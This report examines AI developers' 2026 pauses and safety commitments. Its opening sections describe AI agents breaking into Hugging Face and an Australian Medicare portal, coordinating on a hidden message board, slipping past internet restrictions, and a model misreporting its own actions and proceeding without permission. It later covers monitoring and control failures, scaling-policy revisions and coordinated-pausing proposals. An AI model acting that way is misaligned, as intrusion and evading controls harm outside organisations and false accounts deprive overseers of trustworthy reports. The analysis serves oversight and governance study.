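OpenAI's response to Astra began with a published threshold, but most of the other pauses of 2026 did not. In July OpenAI shut down a research model after agents running on it had broken into Hugging Face. In September it stopped training its most capable models because an agent had got past the company's internet restrictions, and cancelled a release because the new model was less honest than the old one. Anthropic suspended some tests and training after incidents of its own, then postponed its next model without an incident. A company that had planned only for crossing capability thresholds would have had to improvise in each of these cases.

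### Hugging Face: the warnings before the attack

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July while trying to solve tasks in an internal test of cyberattack ability. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told law enforcement about the attack without knowing who was behind it. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

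According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an alert in the company's research network led staff to the agents' activity on 19 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, they learned that OpenAI's own agents were responsible and told Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. Its staff had seen signs of trouble as early as May.

| When | What staff saw | Who dealt with it | What they did |
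|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | An internal team | Observed it, but the leaders of the July response did not know about the board |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to a cyberattack test and the message board | On-call staff | Advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of a shared software server | Security responders and their leaders | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and let tests resume on 7 July |

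By the end of June, on-call staff knew which test was responsible and that its agents were using the message board. Eight days later, the leaders handling the next alert did not know the board existed. Their team repaired the server and removed the passwords agents had been using, but nobody did anything about agents with separate tasks working together. Agents reached the internet again within about a day of the restart.

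The June decision is easier to understand than it looks in hindsight, because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, and an on-call engineer could easily take the alert as a sign that the test was working. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also quotes. In a companion post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI wrote "should" instead of "could".

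OpenAI already had an incident response plan. In August the company promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. Nothing in its account suggests that the team in May had a duty to report what it saw, or that anyone in June had a duty to stop the test.

If the June alert had counted as one of the most severe, the 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted afterwards would probably have changed the decision, because the alert was genuine and staff could not have shown it to be false. But a pause of a day or two might not have prevented the attack, because agents quickly found another way out in July. OpenAI would also have had to keep the tests stopped until somebody understood what the message board was for.

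OpenAI thinks better monitoring would have helped. It was not monitoring the models' written reasoning in these tests, and it estimates that its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. The signals people did see came between six days and about six weeks before the attack. Another alert would have helped only if its recipient was more prepared to stop the test than the staff on call in June were.

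A capability threshold would not have helped much either, because the tests were part of how OpenAI found out what its models could do. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards that protect its products. The test was also extremely hard. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among those 198. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. Testing for a dangerous ability can therefore itself be dangerous, so a test needs its own conditions for stopping.

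Outsiders have examined only part of this history. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' conduct over six days at OpenAI, on behalf of METR and Redwood Research. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. But OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and all three signals in the table came earlier. The agreed scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation. Everything known about who saw the signals and what they did therefore comes from OpenAI.

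### The Medicare portal

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day its staff made the connection. But after discovering in August that its agents had gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June, OpenAI did not notify the Australian government until 10 September. In October it admitted that its response had not been good enough.

Even if OpenAI discovered the access on the last day of August, ten days passed before the people responsible for the portal heard about it. That was at least ten weeks after the access. Once OpenAI knew what had happened, someone at the company had to tell those people, and neither a better evaluation nor a lower threshold would have shortened the delay. In its report of 26 August, OpenAI had listed notifying affected parties among the decisions for which it still needed to clarify who was responsible.

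The invented company's tripwire sheet has the same gap. It names who must decide about the launch but not who must warn an outsider whose systems a model has entered. The company could give that job to the head of security, with a deputy, and require the warning within 24 hours of discovery. Waiting for a complete account would help OpenAI's lawyers more than a government trying to find out whether its systems were safe, so the first notice could be short and admit that the investigation was unfinished.

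### OpenAI's September decisions

In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Maxwell Zeff reported in the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that an agent had gotten through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

The query was trivial compared with breaking into Hugging Face, but it was alarming because OpenAI had spent much of the summer trying to keep agents off the internet. In June the company had let a test continue after a more serious breach, so its September pause, which lasted less than two weeks, suggests that it had become more cautious.

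On 28 September the *Journal* reported that OpenAI had also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had done worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken. It would also continue with a task without asking permission, and at times used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI told the *Journal* that GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models whose training it had paused, although some coverage treated the two decisions as one.

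Capability thresholds describe what a model can do, so they can easily miss a fault like this. GPT-6.1 Astra could have been exactly as capable as the model already on sale and still have been more dangerous to leave unsupervised with someone's files. OpenAI meant its safeguards for Astra's cyber threshold to cover a model acting without authorisation, but the threshold did not measure how often a model would do so.

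The decision is not strong evidence of courage. Sam Altman said on television that it was made in the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its own work, so safety and commercial interest favored the same choice. The *Journal* passages that Mowshowitz quotes don't give a pass mark for honesty, so it is hard to know whether OpenAI would have released a slightly better model. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further training and later versions of GPT-6.

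### Anthropic's pauses in summer and autumn

Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July in which its models had taken unauthorised actions during cyberattack tests. In one, an outside organisation had set up the test environment wrongly and left it open to the internet. Anthropic suspended outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly halted its own. For several weeks it also stopped training unreleased models in its riskier environments to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around them. Axios notes that Anthropic had previously argued that advancing capabilities would not immediately require a pause as long as the company followed its safeguards.

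A capability threshold would not have caught the wrongly configured environment. It might also have missed a problem that Nolan describes, in which Claude Mythos 5 kept acting as if it were in a simulation even after it came across evidence that it was connected to the live internet. More hacking skill would make this problem worse, but the immediate fault was that the model misjudged its environment and carried on.

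If a company suspends tests while training continues, a model can pass an alert threshold without anyone noticing, a risk that suspending a launch does not create. Anthropic reduced this risk by also pausing some training and by restarting its own tests fairly soon. Other companies could adopt a rule that halting dangerous-capability tests also halts any training that depends on the tests' results.

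Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks. The delay put off pretraining, the first stage of training, until January. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights better and raise its standards for alignment. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, Amodei said the decision was preventive and that no safety or security incident had prompted it.

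This was a comparatively easy moment to stop, because before pretraining starts there is no half-trained model to protect and no customer waiting for a promised date. If Anthropic had found the same security weaknesses two months into training, it would have had to either leave valuable weights exposed or interrupt a very expensive run.

Amodei also announced that, after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Staff can use the model immediately for alignment, security and safety work. He called the rule an experiment.

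The rule addresses the same danger as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, but it is much easier to apply, because its 14-day wait can begin without anyone estimating how much AI has sped up progress. Tech Trenches, a technology blog, reports that METR studied this question inside Anthropic from August to October. METR found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, but its range of 1.3 to 3 times is wide enough that people could argue about it for months. The finding also does not show that Anthropic had crossed its threshold, which concerns AI capabilities overall.

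However, two weeks is a short wait. At OpenAI, about two weeks passed between the first message on the agents' board and the internal team's observation in late May. The wait would be more useful if Anthropic also listed what its safety staff must check before it ends and who can extend it.

### What has restarted

Most of the paused work came back within weeks.

| What stopped | Why | What happened next |
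|---|---|---|
| The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack | The attack | OpenAI shut it down and locked away its weights |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The attack | Resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment | Restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments | The incidents disclosed in July | Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still awaiting review or better monitoring |
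| Training of OpenAI's most capable models | An agent got past internet restrictions | Resumed on 1 October |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Dishonesty and acting without permission | Cancelled, though OpenAI may reuse the base model |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Anthropic's own choice | Due to start in January 2027, unless Anthropic extends the delay |

A model can keep running after its developer decides to stop it. OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family by 23 July. They then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. A response plan should therefore list everywhere a model runs and include saved versions that only a few researchers use.

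OpenAI's largest training run was still on hold on 26 August, and it restarted on 28 August, according to the company's later post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI may well have had good evidence of alignment by then, but its condition for restarting was so vague that nobody outside the company could tell whether OpenAI had met it or had simply waited long enough.

### Discretion and predictable rules

These pauses are a fairly strong argument for letting executives stop work whenever they are worried. People who write a threshold have to describe the danger in advance, and in early 2026 few of them would have thought of agents leaving each other messages on a software server. OpenAI could drop a dishonest model without proving that it had crossed a threshold. Anthropic could postpone a training run because its security was not good enough yet, even though no test result required it.

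However, the staff who let OpenAI's test continue on 27 June were also using discretion, and they made a worse decision than a simple rule would have produced, despite having more information than the rule would have needed. People using discretion also tend to be swayed by whatever pressure is strongest at the time. After Hugging Face, that pressure favoured caution, but in a quieter year it might favour going ahead with the next launch.

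Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In an interview for WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*, she called OpenAI's decision to take more time a good one. But she thought all the AI companies were "kind of improvising as they go", because there is no settled science for developing their systems safely.

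Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level. The pauses in the table do not meet that definition, because each covered only one company and none specified a capability level.

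Adler also complained that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. A company can waste the time it gains from a delay. A six-week pause in which engineers finish protecting the model's weights is more useful than a six-month pause in which the company just waits for the bad publicity to fade.

The demand for verification is harder to meet. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. The 14-day rule is also hard to verify, because Amodei's essay does not say that anyone will check compliance or record which jobs used the new model. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt.

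Tech Trenches does believe that Anthropic moved something. The company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. Because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, this is reasonable evidence that a delay happened, but weaker evidence of its length or the reasons for it. Amodei himself wrote in the November essay, which Mowshowitz quotes, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

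A cancelled release is somewhat easier to check, because anybody can see that GPT-6.1 Astra is not on sale. A paused training run looks the same from outside as one still going. A company could make a pause verifiable by giving an outside assessor a dated document that states the original start date, the work it is stopping and its conditions for restarting. The assessor could later compare the document with the record of jobs on the company's chips. Anthropic could have done this with its November date without revealing anything useful to competitors.

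A company can use both discretion and rules. Whenever somebody stops work for a reason that was not on its list of triggers, the company can add that reason to the list. OpenAI has begun to do this by drafting triggers for agents that try to get around boundaries, coordinate without authorisation or bypass another organisation's security. If the internal team had had such a list in May, it would have known that what it had seen required a call, and whom to call.

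## Keeping the commitment when it becomes costly

A company usually promises to pause before any pause is due, so the promise costs it very little at the time. Suppose the company in the Friday example promises to hold back any model whose dangers it can't rule out until safeguards are ready. It expects such a delay to last eight weeks and cost $5 million a week, and it estimates a 5% chance of one each year. The promise therefore has an expected cost of $2 million a year when the directors sign it, but that rises to $40 million on the day a model fails the test, when a rival may be launching in three weeks. The directors who signed the promise can then meet over the weekend and rewrite it.

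A company may have honest reasons for moving a threshold once its commitment becomes expensive to keep. By then it knows more about the model than it did when it set the threshold, and it may conclude, sometimes correctly, that it set it in the wrong place. A good commitment therefore has to let the company correct a mistake without letting it move the threshold just to avoid an expense.

### What Anthropic had promised

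Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company publicly promised that it would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. During pretraining, staff would compare each new model with the model that had required ASL-3 security. If the new one was at least as capable and the security wasn't yet in place, Anthropic would pause training until it was. The company also promised to warn staff that such pauses might happen.

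The promise always had an exception, which GovAI traces to the first version in 2023. Under that version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version made the exception much broader. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangered the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its requirements, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

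In version 2.2 this exception was in a footnote near the end. GovAI found that many people had understood the pause commitment as binding, and that Anthropic had not corrected them.

Anthropic had also dropped a smaller promise in March 2025, with much less attention: to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, by a freelance journalist, drew attention to the missing ASL-4 commitment when Claude Opus 4 came out that May. The company's page of past versions did not highlight the change, although a marked-up copy linked from the page discussed it. Publishing revisions does little to deter a company from weakening its commitments if nobody notices for two months.

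### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations if other companies do not.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
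|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready | Restrict deployment and further scaling, and pause training if security is inadequate | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | ASL-3 protections or better, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft by governments | Expected at the higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
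| Models that could replace an entry-level AI researcher | A written case that the risks from misaligned goals are acceptable | No separate threshold, though Risk Reports may cover some of this |
| Publishing changes to the policy | Before they take effect | On or before the day they take effect |

The revision changed the starting point for future safeguards, though GovAI points out that it did not remove any already in use. Anthropic now begins with modest requirements that it will raise if competitors are careful or far behind, whereas it used to begin with demanding ones that it might lower if competitors were careless.

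An appendix sets out when Anthropic would delay AI development and deployment. If it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until it at least matches them. It also promises a significant effort to adopt any better safeguard a competitor uses, if it can do so at similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

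In version 3.0, "highly capable" meant able to compress two years of AI progress into one. So neither promise to delay covers a model that is dangerous in some other way, such as one that could help an expert team design a new biological weapon.

Neither promise applies when one careless competitor is close behind, which is the case Anthropic gives as its reason for rewriting the policy. Under version 2.2, doubt about a model's abilities meant stronger safeguards, but under the appendix, Anthropic has no clear duty to delay if staff can't tell how careful the competitors are. If it had five relevant competitors and was independently 90% confident about the safety of each, it would be only about 59% confident about all five, which is hardly strong evidence.

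Anthropic softened this in April 2026 by adding that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. It describes that revision as mostly clarification. The new sentence makes it easier for staff to propose a pause but doesn't oblige anyone to agree to one. Later pauses in 2026 show that Anthropic was willing to stop voluntarily, at least while its competitors were also under pressure to be careful.

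### The argument for rewriting it

Anthropic's main argument is that this is a collective action problem, because the danger to the world depends on what all the leading developers do. If the most careful one stops and the rest continue, the least careful set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* quotes Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously.

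In its announcement, Anthropic gave three further reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, so reaching one did not produce evidence that would persuade other companies or governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report on protecting model weights in which RAND, a research organisation, found that security against the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

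Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, doesn't think a unilateral pause was ever the main purpose of such policies. His 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment suggested that companies include an escape clause for when a less careful rival was close to overtaking them. In his view, a rigid commitment helps only if the people making it can be confident it will still be right years later, and the most useful targets are ambitious but achievable. ASL-3 protection against people trying to trick the model was such a target, and many departments cooperated to reach it. He didn't consider the higher security levels achievable, because he saw no way to reach them in time without slowing the company drastically, perhaps for years.

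Karnofsky also doubts that a unilateral pause by Anthropic would persuade anybody. He expects that at present it would make the company look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff. He accepts that such a pause might be right in some future circumstances, but doesn't trust himself to describe them in advance. He works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has a personal stake in the company's success, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

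GovAI thinks the collective-action problem is real, but worries that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A Risk Report that admits a high risk and justifies going ahead will probably attract less scrutiny than breaking a public promise to pause would have. A pause would also have been a credible sign of danger, and might have prompted the collective action that Anthropic says is missing. Other companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's and may now weaken them without adding anything in return. GovAI also argues that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for it.

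A more basic objection is that a company that matches its least careful competitor is no longer being careful. If each developer justifies its pace by pointing to the others, they can all keep taking a risk that none of them would have chosen. Any company can make this collective-action argument at any time, so the argument doesn't help a company decide when to stop relying on it.

Anthropic conceded in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the old promise and invoked the exception when a reckless rival appeared. GovAI prefers what Anthropic did to that alternative, because relying on the exception would have given the company a reason to understate how much danger its own models added. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says Anthropic is basically giving up on hard commitments, but agrees that breaking them openly is better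 than breaking them silently later, especially just before a release.

By that measure, Anthropic handled the 2026 revision better than the one in May 2025, which relaxed a standard eight days before Anthropic had to meet it. But the timing in 2026 was still somewhat uncomfortable, because in the same month Anthropic said it was finding it harder to rule out that its newest model had crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Being honest about a weak commitment also doesn't make up for its weakness. GovAI suggests stronger commitments that Anthropic could have made without fear of falling far behind, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a set level.

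### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI added its own exception in April 2025. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

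These conditions are better than a bare right to match competitors, mainly because OpenAI can't use the clause in secret, but they still let the company decide whether it has met them. If a rival has released a dangerous model with no safeguards, almost any protection would count as "more protective". OpenAI could also argue that, with that model already available, a second one would make little difference. That might be true of a published recipe for a weapon, but much less so of cyberattacks, where a second capable model could give more attackers access or find different flaws.

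A stronger version would require an outside body to confirm what the rival had done, and would end the reduction after, say, 60 days unless that body renewed it. Otherwise the lower standard could easily outlast the rival's mistake.

### Banks that regulators must close

American banking law limits regulators' discretion to put off painful decisions. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the eventual losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with a system called prompt corrective action, under which regulators must impose increasingly severe restrictions as a bank's capital (roughly, what would be left for its owners after it paid its debts) falls.

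The rules use several ratios, and a bank's category depends on its worst one. The simplest compares capital with total assets.

| Category | Capital as a share of assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | At least 4% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | It must submit a plan to restore its capital, normally within 45 days, and limit its growth |
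| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Regulators must go further, for example by requiring a share sale or a merger, and executives need approval for bonuses |
| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less, on a stricter measure | Regulators must place it in receivership or conservatorship within 90 days, unless they justify another course |

The regulator can extend the 90 days only if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which pays insured depositors when a bank fails, agrees that another course would protect its fund better. Both agencies must reconsider that decision at intervals, and after roughly nine months to a year the exceptions become very narrow. If a failure costs the fund a large amount, the regulator's inspector general has to investigate why. The default is therefore to close the bank, and an official who wants to wait has to justify the delay.

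Studies of the system's effects are mixed. Aggarwal and Jacques (2001) found that in the years after it took effect, banks raised their capital ratios without taking on more credit risk. But banks were also recovering from a recession and adapting to other capital rules at the time, so it is hard to credit the law with all of the improvement.

The financial crisis was a harder test. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the system in 2011 and found that every bank that went through it because of falling capital and then failed caused a loss to the insurance fund. As a share of assets, these losses were similar to those from failed banks that had not gone through the system. Regulators told the GAO that the system still encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. The GAO thought the main weakness was that capital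 usually falls only after bad loans and poor management have done their damage, when it may be too late to save the bank.

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023 without triggering the system. It had bought many long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and they lost value as rates rose. Accounting rules let the bank record the bonds it intended to keep at roughly what it had paid, and on the official measure it was well capitalised. At the end of 2022 those bonds were worth about $15 billion less than their recorded value, while the bank's parent company had about $16 billion of equity and $212 billion of assets. Subtracting the loss would have left around $1 billion of equity, or 0.5% of assets. That rough figure ignores tax, but it is far below the 2% at which regulators must act.

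On 8 March the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss and needed to raise money. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and were expected to withdraw about $100 billion more the day after. A 90-day deadline would have been too long to help, even if something had triggered it.

Supervisors, who could act at their own discretion, didn't save the bank either. The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, found that they had identified many of the weaknesses but hadn't acted forcefully or quickly enough. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The mandatory rule relied on the wrong number, and supervisors had better information but no deadline for acting on it.

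An AI company could easily repeat this mistake by tying its only mandatory halt to a test score. The score may stay below the threshold because testers didn't draw out the model's full ability, just as the bank's ratio stayed high because of how it recorded its bonds. Incidents, overdue tests and unresolved security findings should also be able to trigger the mandatory steps. For example, if three serious findings had been open for 60 days, the company could be required to stop further training until the safety officer closed them.

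### Pausing together

A bank that obeys the rules knows that its competitors face them too. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed something similar for AI developers in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers, or outside evaluators, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails the tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
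3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the capability, and developers put suitable precautions in place.
5. Each developer resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

In the simplest version, companies pause voluntarily under public pressure. They could instead sign an agreement to pause, or hire the same auditor and all promise to pause if it finds a danger in any of their models. Governments could also require the pauses by law.

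An example with invented figures shows why a company might be tempted to break a commitment to pause. Suppose two companies each lose $20 million if both pause. If only one pauses, it loses $70 million because customers leave, and the other gains $50 million. Each company that carries on also creates a risk with an expected cost of $30 million to each of the two companies.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
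|---|---|---|
| You pause | You lose $20 million | You lose $100 million |
| You continue | You gain $20 million | You lose $60 million |

Each company does better by continuing, whatever its rival does, so both continue and lose $60 million each. Both would prefer to pause together and lose $20 million each. An agreement with a penalty of more than $40 million for continuing would make pausing the better choice whatever the other company did. This would work only if each company could check what the other was doing, which is hard when training runs are secret.

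Karnofsky thinks this is too optimistic about present competition, because some companies would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. A developer that believed there was no danger would leave the $30 million risks out of its calculation. It would then rather have both companies continue than have both pause, so it would have no reason to sign.

Antitrust law is another obstacle, which Alaga and Schuett consider especially important. Competitors who agree to stop developing products are restricting competition, whatever their motives. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The association argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept danger from competition as a defence. A pausing agreement might be treated differently because it would be narrower and temporary, but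 a company's lawyers would have good reason to worry. A shared auditor would reduce direct contact between competitors, but they would still be agreeing to stop. A legal requirement to pause would largely avoid the problem.

Developers have moved somewhat closer to the scheme since 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities, which could help with the third step. Fortune (2026) describes a letter calling for a government-backed mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both their companies endorsed it within hours. American law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government to regulate them, so signing the letter carried much less legal risk than a private agreement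 would.

Some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses that followed at Anthropic and OpenAI. It may have helped, but both companies had also just disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, which was reason enough to stop. METR agreed to review incidents at both companies, which gives them something like a shared auditor, but that is much less than the authority to tell both companies to pause when one finds a danger.

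### Making a promise harder to rewrite

A company that can't rely on its competitors or the law can still make its own promises harder to change. Every method of doing this has a drawback if the threshold turns out to be wrong.

| Method | How it discourages a convenient change | Cost when the threshold is badly drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing reasons | Staff and outsiders can challenge the explanation | Very little, since the change can take effect the same day |
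| A notice period | The change comes too late to help the model that prompted it | The bad threshold stays in force until the period ends |
| Outside consent | Somebody without a launch target can refuse | A cautious or poorly informed outsider may block a good correction |
| A contract | The other party can sue or collect a payment | The company has to renegotiate, perhaps with several parties |
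| A statute | The company can't change it alone, and competitors face it too | Correcting it may take years |

Anthropic publishes changes to its commitments, but it has no fixed notice period and doesn't need outside consent to make them. It relaxed its security standard in May 2025. A 90-day notice period would have delayed that change until 12 August, almost three months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.

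A contract depends on somebody wanting to enforce it. A customer waiting for the new model would probably be happy to waive a clause that delayed it, so the other party should be an insurer or a charity with no interest in an early launch. The payment for breaking the promise also has to be large enough to deter the company. If an eight-week delay would cost the invented company $40 million, it could break the promise, make a $10 million payment, and still be $30 million better off.

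Statutes are the strongest protection against reversing the commitment later, but the bank rules show that a bad trigger can stay in law for decades. The GAO and others had warned since the 1990s that capital was a late indicator of trouble. In 2011 the GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, and in 2024, after Silicon Valley Bank failed, it was still asking Congress to consider requiring them. The banking law reduces this problem somewhat by fixing the consequences while letting regulators set most of the ratios. An AI statute could similarly require a halt at a dangerous level of capability and let a regulator define the tests.

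Companies sometimes need to correct their own policies. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In October 2024 the company decided that the abilities it had described didn't justify ASL-3 protections, and made the threshold a checkpoint for further testing instead. If that judgement was right, under a fixed rule engineers would have had to build protections that weren't needed yet, perhaps delaying more urgent work.

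A notice period costs little if the company discovers such a mistake while its models are still well below the threshold. It becomes expensive only when a model is already being held back, which is also when a company's reasons for a change deserve the most suspicion. The invented company could let stricter rules take effect immediately and require 90 days' notice, written reasons and an outside trustee's consent for looser ones. If a faulty threshold blocked a harmless model for all 90 days, the delay would cost about $64 million. The company could reduce that to $10 million by letting the trustee shorten the notice to two weeks, provided the safety officer also certified that the test was measuring the wrong thing.

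## Legal duties, outside checks and the government's part

The invented company chose its own trustee and could eventually replace one who proved too strict, but it can't replace a government. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers and take their models off the market. But most of the new laws require a company to follow a safety policy that it writes itself, so it can comply easily by keeping the policy vague.

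### Europe's code on owners and resources

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe. They must test the models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that these duties apply once training takes more than 10^25 calculations. It doesn't specify whom a company should put in charge or how many engineers it should assign.

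Those details are in the safety chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A company that doesn't sign must satisfy the Act in some other way. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, the independent experts who led the drafting, wrote in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) that even following the Code is not conclusive evidence of obeying the Act.

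The Code's eighth commitment divides responsibility for risk into four parts. It also describes an arrangement that a large company can adopt to be presumed compliant.

| Responsibility | Who holds it in the Code's model arrangement | Nearest match in the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body | The board committee |
| Ownership, including the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products | The product lead |
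| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run research or products | The safety officer |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate | The outside reviewer |

The Code gives "Head of Product" as an example of a risk owner, so the person with the launch target could also be the person who manages the danger. This is reasonable in that an executive who creates a risk should have to answer for it. The monitoring executive provides a check, but the Code gives that executive no veto and doesn't require a deputy or a deadline for the decision. A company could follow the model arrangement and still not know who can postpone a Tuesday launch if a warning comes on Friday evening.

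The Code is more specific about resources than the Seoul commitments are. Management must oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for risk. The amounts must be "appropriate" to the risks, but the Code sets no minimum and doesn't require a company to hold anything in reserve. The invented company keeps 2,300 chips available for a warning. A rival that only planned to borrow chips could also call its arrangements appropriate, and an inspector who disagreed would have to argue that they weren't.

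The Code does contain a rule for stopping. A signatory may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or foreseeably soon won't be, it must fix the problem before proceeding, and if necessary hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It must include a safety margin for uncertainties such as tests that fail to reveal a model's full ability. It must also estimate when its models will reach the next level of risk and describe the safeguards they would then need, which is most of the information needed to set an alert threshold. The rule's weakness is that the company decides what "acceptable" means and whether its model qualifies.

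### What Brussels can enforce

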